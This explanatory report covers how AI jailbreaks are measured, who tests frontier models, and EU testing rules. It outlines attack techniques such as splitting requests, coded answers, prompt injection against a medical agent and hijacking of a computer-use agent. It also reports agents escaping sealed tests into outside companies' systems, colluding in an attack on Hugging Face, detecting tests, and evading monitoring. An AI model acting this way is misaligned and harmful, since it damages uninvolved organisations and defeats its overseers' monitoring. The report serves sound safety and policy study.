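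Developers are trying to agree on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The draft rates jailbreaks for hacking from 0 to 3 on each of four measures: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond what other tools already offer gets 0 for ability gained. The forum was taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advised against relying on the scale before then.

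Prompt writers usually record only whether the model refused. This is enough when a prompt asks for a slur, because the slur is itself harmful and nobody has to check whether the output would work.

### Counting the hours, then repairing and testing again

Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant, though they cautiously describe the total as "over 3,000". Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total, roughly $20 per estimated hour. Outlier advertised higher rates for ordinary expert tasks, so people with better-paid work available had little financial reason to stay for weeks. The researchers acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger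 attacks.

The participants submitted 113 reports. None got even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. At the stricter standard, the most successful tester got answers to six of the ten across all their reports.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, according to The Decoder. An online summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 339 active participants and more than 300,000 interactions. The system held for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak, so the first test alone would have given readers too much confidence in the system.

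Later rounds show how repair and retesting should work. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in a kind of code. One of the old classifiers checked only the answer, so it couldn't always decode it. Anthropic replaced both old classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question, then invited people to attack the new system. Cunningham and colleagues count a break as "high-risk" if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

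| Anthropic's system | Queries from testers | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty (half-detail standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |

The new classifier had less than half as many high-risk breaks per query, but that rate is based on only two breaks. If the systems had been equally strong and every query had carried the same small chance of success, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 breaks about a quarter of the time. The hours also suggest that the new classifier is stronger, but testers reported their own hours, and the figure of 100 is based on only one person's time.

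Next, Anthropic built a two-stage version that needed less computation, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Testers sent it 569,000 queries and found five high-risk breaks. None of the five got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result holds only for the people who took part.

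The final version also checks the model's internal activity. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without producing a universal jailbreak at that stricter standard, and Cunningham and colleagues found it the most robust of the systems they tested.

Replaying old attacks is a poor substitute for a new round of testing. After the HackerOne bounty, an improved classifier blocked more of the participants' old prompts than the original had. Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may overstate the new system's robustness, since nobody had been trying to beat it.

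Repairs can also be urgent. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic dealt with the problem and brought the model back on July 1. A developer under such pressure may be tempted to block only the reported prompt, which would leave similar prompts working, so it has particular reason to let skilled attackers try the repaired version.

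Contractors who write prompts usually submit their work without seeing the repaired model. This does little harm early in development, when the model will soon change anyway, or if the developer has others to retest it before release.

### Why effort is more informative than a count of failures

The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so pass-or-fail results alone would not distinguish one system from another. It also records how long its experts needed, which varies widely. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025, still the only edition as of late October 2026) compares two models released six months apart. Both eventually gave answers about biological misuse that they should have refused. One took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The other took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times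 as much effort.

The institute found that the improvement was uneven. Other recent systems still fell to simple, widely known jailbreaks, and even well-defended models were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. By 2026 its red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express. The drop from the earlier seven hours doesn't show that safeguards had got slightly worse, because the two tests concerned different kinds of harm.

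A count of successful attacks reveals little about how secure an AI system is. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large contest on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete for money to break AI systems. Participants attacked AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. In one example, an attacker sent a medical assistant several messages and got it to open and disclose another patient's records. Participants also tried to get agents to produce malicious code and misinformation. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported the contest's 62,000 or so successful attacks as harmful behaviours. They made up about 3.4 per cent of all attempts, but neither figure measures how long a determined person would need to get at a hospital's records.

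In the competition data, the AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's resistance to attack and its score on a general test of ability (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Buyers therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant to attack.

Success rates can make a defence look harmful. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, people attacked six models with and without a filter called PromptGuard, and for five of the six, a higher percentage of attempts succeeded with the filter on. For one of Google's models, the rate was 9.3 per cent without the filter and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter probably didn't make the attacks easier. An open contest mixes experts with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the success rate depends heavily on who takes part.

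Money is another way to measure effort. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and deliberately left out adaptive attacks, as its co-founder Adam Gleave explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Since an adaptive attacker could only do better, the results are solid evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weak, but much weaker evidence that the other two models are strong.

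The same caution applies whenever testers report that they found no break. If breaks occur at a steady average rate *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is exp(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. So a test with no breaks can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/*T*. Ten hours without a break can't exclude a rate of one break every three hours or so. Anthropic's 1,700 hours can't exclude one universal jailbreak every 570 hours, and ten people working full time would put in 570 hours in about a week and a half. These limits apply only to attackers with the same skill and access as the testers, so readers can learn almost nothing from "no break found" unless they also know the testers' hours, skill and access.

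The effort needed to find an attack also has a weakness as a measure, because only the first attacker has to make that effort. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, the next person can copy it in a minute. The Frontier Model Forum's draft sensibly scores ease of discovery separately from ease of use.

### What a strong test can still miss

Few people can do this work. The AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, has roughly 100 employees for all its research, while developers constantly release new models. Automation helps somewhat. In February 2026, the institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its blog listings.

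Evaluators can also reuse what people have found. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, draws on 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations to test each new model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3 per cent for one of Nvidia's open models. Stating the number of attacks makes these rates more useful. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

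Evaluators may also have only days or weeks to test a model that criminals can then attack for a year. Time limits affect AI attackers as well as human ones. In 2026 the institute found that giving agents more computing power in its tests changed how capable they appeared.

Results go out of date when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and sometimes sooner. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building to test hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours, and the institute said a model had solved the test the first time it was used. The models worked without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show how easily the public could get such help. But it does affect the threat model, because a jailbreak that once produced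 mediocre hacking advice may produce something far more dangerous on a newer model.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it then refuses more often than it would in ordinary use, its safeguards will look better than they are. If it hides what it can do, evaluators may underestimate the danger. For its 2025 report, the AI Security Institute used software to search more than 2,700 of its test records for cases where a model planned to underperform. It found none, but in a few records a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The software could read only what the models had written, so it might have missed some cases.

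In April 2026, the AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was. The institute reported that the agent still identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can discover a great deal about who is testing it, but not that the discovery makes it behave better or worse. The agent was also free to explore a computer system, which gave it far more information than a chatbot has when answering one question.

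Evaluators may be able to reduce the problem by testing the live service through ordinary accounts, as Covalen's contractors did in the Cannes project, but with the developer's permission. A model would then have fewer clues that the person asking for burglary advice was a tester.

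## Does it matter who employs the testers and who controls the findings?

"Independent" can refer to four things about a test: who pays for it, who chooses the target, who may stop it, and who may publish the results. A developer could hire outside testers to attack its chatbot, tell them which version to attack, stop them on the second day and never release their report. It could still call them independent because they aren't on its staff. A university researcher with her own grant has no financial tie to the developer, but her grant does little to make the test independent if the developer lets her test only last year's model and has to approve her paper.

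### A war game that the organisers restarted

Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) describes a famous case in which the organisers of a US military war game overruled their red team. Joint Forces Command ran the game, Millennium Challenge 2002, in the summer of that year. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

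Van Riper expected the blue team to listen in on his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet approached, he struck first with missiles and small boats, and in the simulation he sank much of it, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and continued the game. They also told the red team to switch on its air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and later complained publicly that the organisers had scripted the result.

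The organisers argued that stopping after the first attack would have wasted the remaining days, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises and the game was also meant to test new methods of command. This is a good defence of restoring the ships, since everyone could learn from the defeat and still learn more by playing on. It is weaker as a defence of the later restrictions, because the command had said beforehand that the red team would be free to win. In its own report, the command eventually conceded that its limits on the red team had scripted the end of the game.

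A developer can restart a test for equally good reasons. If testers break the burglary chatbot on the first morning, the developer can sensibly record the failure, repair the chatbot and ask them to continue. But the developer would mislead people if it forbade the trick that worked and then announced that the chatbot had survived a week of attacks.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

A commercial AI tester has described similar pressure. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Two worked for firms that tested other companies' systems. One of them said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they needed to "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later.

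The other had attacked weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and made the software produce fake weather disasters. These had entertaining touches that managers at first thought they could use for promotion on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The team had found a weakness in the system's basic design that the defenders had no way to fix.

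Late testing makes this sort of conflict more likely. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described work that began just before release. By then, a design flaw can delay the launch, and managers may blame the people who found it. An outsourcing firm may also have a reason to test the product leniently, because it wants the client to hire it again, though Ren and colleagues don't establish that this was the motive in either case.

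The red teams were often small and junior. The first outsourced tester described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another participant's red team had four part-time interns. Building defences takes a lot of work, so a larger blue team isn't suspicious in itself, but a junior tester may find it hard to tell 17 senior colleagues that their system is broken.

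Some participants also had little say over what to look for. A government project invited a risk expert to test its chatbot. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and he and his colleagues wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would repeat any of them. They had some freedom in their methods, and a manager told them to use their imaginations instead of copying tricks already published online. But a failure meant that the chatbot had used a term on the list, so the test would miss dangerous medical advice that contained none of them.

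People working in-house faced these limits too. An employee of a social media company whose AI system commented on users' posts said his team divided up a keyword list and discussed only the assigned words. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up described heavy pressure when early results fell short of the standard for Apple's App Store. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would be more likely to pursue the worst offender.

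University researchers had more freedom to share their findings. Two told Ren and colleagues that university testers reported directly to the models' regulators, which companies generally avoided doing.

This is a small study of one country. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal introductions, and more than half had under a year's experience. The accounts come only from the testers, not their managers. Two outsourced testers are too few to show that outsourcing makes the pressure worse, especially since in-house staff described pressure too. The interviews do show how a company can weaken a red team without telling it to falsify anything.

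### Specialist evaluators are contractors too

The experts who spend weeks attacking a model also usually work under an agreement with its developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named three private organisations that had tested its models: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo looks for models that deceive their developers. Pattern Labs, a security firm, is now called Irregular. *Specialist evaluators* like these are outside organisations whose expert staff test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards.

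One company can also supply both contractor testing and independent evaluation. Scale AI, whose freelancers have written prompts about murder, announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would test models using methods developed with the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers could decide whether to share their results with the institute.

Testers differ more in how they are paid. According to a METR funding update, the nonprofit raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It doesn't take developers' money for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. METR can refuse a developer's terms more easily than a worker who depends on the next batch of prompts to pay the rent. Other experts are in between. Gillespie and colleagues note that developers compensate some of them with prestige, job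 opportunities or free model use instead of cash.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could put both the evaluation contract and its other business with Anthropic at risk.

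An evaluator that is funded by charities and takes no fee from a developer still depends on that developer for future access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the project. It let companies withdraw silently, contested only some redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim.

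Developers can also deny testers access to a model, even when the testers work for a government. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute's staff had the skill to test the model and no financial reason to please Anthropic, but they could not do a pre-release test without access.

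### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of an attack on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face shows how much a developer can control even when an outside evaluator takes no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. Two of the investigators were from METR and the third was from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

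OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. Readers can therefore learn a great deal from the report about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well.

The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI's premises. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They had about 285 agent transcripts during the first two visits and about 1,300 by the end. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves, and they couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

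Nobody could read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents made mistakes, some of which took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

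OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it, and they said it had not. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

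According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a fuller inquiry would also need to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR expected that to take weeks or months.

### When a test has to stop

Someone should be able to stop the testers, even if they are independent. In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real companies during hacking tests run by Irregular. Tom's Guide describes how Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed, onto the open internet and then into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents of its models going beyond the intended boundaries. It blamed a combination of the test settings, the controls and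 the models' growing abilities.

Anthropic temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that Anthropic resumed them after imposing new requirements on the organisations that run high-risk tests. The models had entered the systems of companies that never agreed to take part, so the case for stopping was much stronger than in Millennium Challenge, where the damage was simulated.

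Anyone with the power to stop a dangerous test can also stop an embarrassing one, and outsiders may not be able to tell why it was stopped. A developer could make the reason easier to judge by agreeing beforehand on when a test must stop, then letting the testers publish who stopped it, when and why. The outsourced team in China had no such arrangement.

### What became of the September pledges

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a White House document that included a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the steps are voluntary.

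Negotiations over publication were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly call them unjustified.

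Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes the daily work well, but Anthropic had invited METR, and a bank can't choose its regulator.

Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights later.

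OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo would have a team of six at the company for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR would study misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce, another research organisation, would spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

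This access was valuable but much more limited than an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

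Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

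Apollo's publication terms, as thezvi quotes them, let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its case. It can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

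Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, both the approved list and employees' fear are keeping information from assessors.

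By December 2026, the pledges had led to agreements but few published findings. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November. It had been publishing similar reviews since 2025, so these two don't show how much employee-level access adds. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would run into 2027.

An earlier pilot better shows what inside access can uncover. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. This time, the evaluators couldn't independently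 disclose the redactions.

The table compares these arrangements with contract testing.

| Testers | What they could see, and for how long | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Contract prompt writers | The task and its instructions, often without the client's name, for as long as the work lasted | The client and vendor, usually through a secrecy agreement |
| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, over six days | OpenAI could redact, and the investigators could say if it removed anything important |
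| METR and Redwood, on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, over three weeks | Public summary only, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | METR, apart from narrow redactions that it may criticise |
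| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff, over four months | Apollo, subject to redactions and rules on employees' statements |

In each of these agreements, the developer decided what the testers could see. The specialists had much more access than prompt writers, and most could tell the public at least some of what they found.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a jailbreak can help people use it. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether the company had hidden too much, without revealing the sensitive details.

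### The case for insiders

The best argument for in-house testing is that employees can see more and get faults fixed sooner. They can study the training code, attack a model months before release, and show a fault to the person who can fix it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often have limited access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. Wijk and colleagues spent part of their six days working out how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them.

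Insiders may also be the only people who can test the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. The institute couldn't properly test that version, so it couldn't confirm the fix. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, which slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI also cited outside red teamers.

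Transformer's complaint, like much of the case for insiders, is really an argument for giving outsiders better access. METR's team at Anthropic shows that people can see a company's internal systems without being its employees.

Outside testers can also get flaws fixed quickly. In 2025, experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that the experts at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*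 reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is OpenAI's account of a success, so it may not be typical. Some faults are also harder to repair, such as the flaw in the Chinese weather software, which was too deep to fix quickly no matter who found it. But the CAISI case shows that a fast repair depends less on who employs the tester than on whether the developer is ready to act on the report.

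Insiders' knowledge can also narrow their search. One participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training and become less creative. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly. A developer therefore benefits from both kinds of tester, with insiders working from the start of development and outsiders looking for what the insiders missed.

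### Outsiders whom nobody invited

Even the most generous of these agreements covers only people the developer has chosen. Other researchers can attack a public chatbot through an ordinary account, but doing so may break its terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argue that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages useful safety research. They ask developers to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbour).

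Developers may worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The protections Longpre and colleagues propose would cover only people who follow the disclosure rules, and a developer could still act against anyone who used a jailbreak to cause harm. But it would sometimes be difficult to decide who acted in good faith, and a developer deciding alone could favour its friends. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could help decide which researchers get access.

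Protecting researchers doesn't help much if their findings don't reach the people who can act on them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report flaws on a standard form, that developers set up programmes to receive the reports, and that a shared system pass them on to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without it, a researcher might have to contact every developer separately, and any she missed would remain vulnerable.

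The disclosure rules would probably have excluded Covalen's Cannes project, which tested other companies' chatbots in secret.

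## What do laws and standards require?

Most laws on AI testing let the developer decide who attacks its model, and some don't require an attack at all. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models probably couldn't comply by paying a contractor to send the model scripted prompts. That would mostly be enough in the United States, because state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

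### The EU's duty to attack

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the European market. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks.

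The article doesn't specify who should do the testing, how long they should have or what makes a test adversarial. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. A developer could therefore argue that ten contractors with a list of prompts had done adversarial testing. But the developer would have trouble showing that this testing was state of the art, since Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attack prompts can make a weak defence look almost perfect.

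The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Developers who don't sign it must still obey the Act. *Article 55* requires them to show the European Commission that they comply in another adequate way, unless they follow a recognised European standard. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Every assessment must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories may use red teaming, benchmarks or other methods, but some of the testing must be open-ended to find unexpected behaviour. Testers must also be able to draw out as much of the model's capability as the criminals in the developer's risk scenarios could. If the developer relies on safeguards to keep the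 risk acceptable, it must find out how well they withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks.

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the specific risk. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Because these are only examples, a skilled person without them could join the team, but a team of only general prompt writers would not be qualified to judge a model's advice on biological weapons.

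The team also needs adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. That is far longer than an afternoon of contractor testing, but it has to cover designing the tests and analysing the results as well as attacking the model.

The Code still allows scripted prompts. During development, signatories can run lighter checks, including automated ones, that don't have to meet these standards. A contractor's prompts could also form part of the full assessment, but not all of it.

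### When the EU requires outsiders

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment or was on sale before the Code came out. Among other things, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, so a company could rarely use this exception for its most capable model yet.

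The second exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses the exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can do this work, so developers may sometimes have a genuine reason to use the exception.

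To count as independent under the Code, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An outsourcing firm that gets 30 per cent of its revenue from one client, as Appen did from Google, would probably fail this test. It is less clear whether a single fee makes a specialist firm dependent. If it did, the Code would exclude every paid evaluator and leave only governments, universities and nonprofits such as METR. The definition mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies, which suggests its drafters expected some evaluators to have a contract with the developer.

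After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission. They also can't sue evaluators or revoke their access for testing or publishing, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Signatories normally can't delay evaluators' publications for more than 30 business days.

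This protection resembles the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But the developer selects these evaluators using criteria it publishes, so the protection may not help a researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

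The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked what access developers had given outside evaluators and how they had followed up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. A developer can't answer those questions just by saying that it red-teamed the model.

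In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her remarks. She went further than the wording of Article 55, which doesn't explicitly require outside testers. That requirement is in the voluntary Code. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff had tested the model just as well, but the Commission would assess that argument, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest it would be sceptical.

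Virkkunen also said that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their AI agents' attacks on other organisations, and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations might begin in December or January. The Commission said that so far it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

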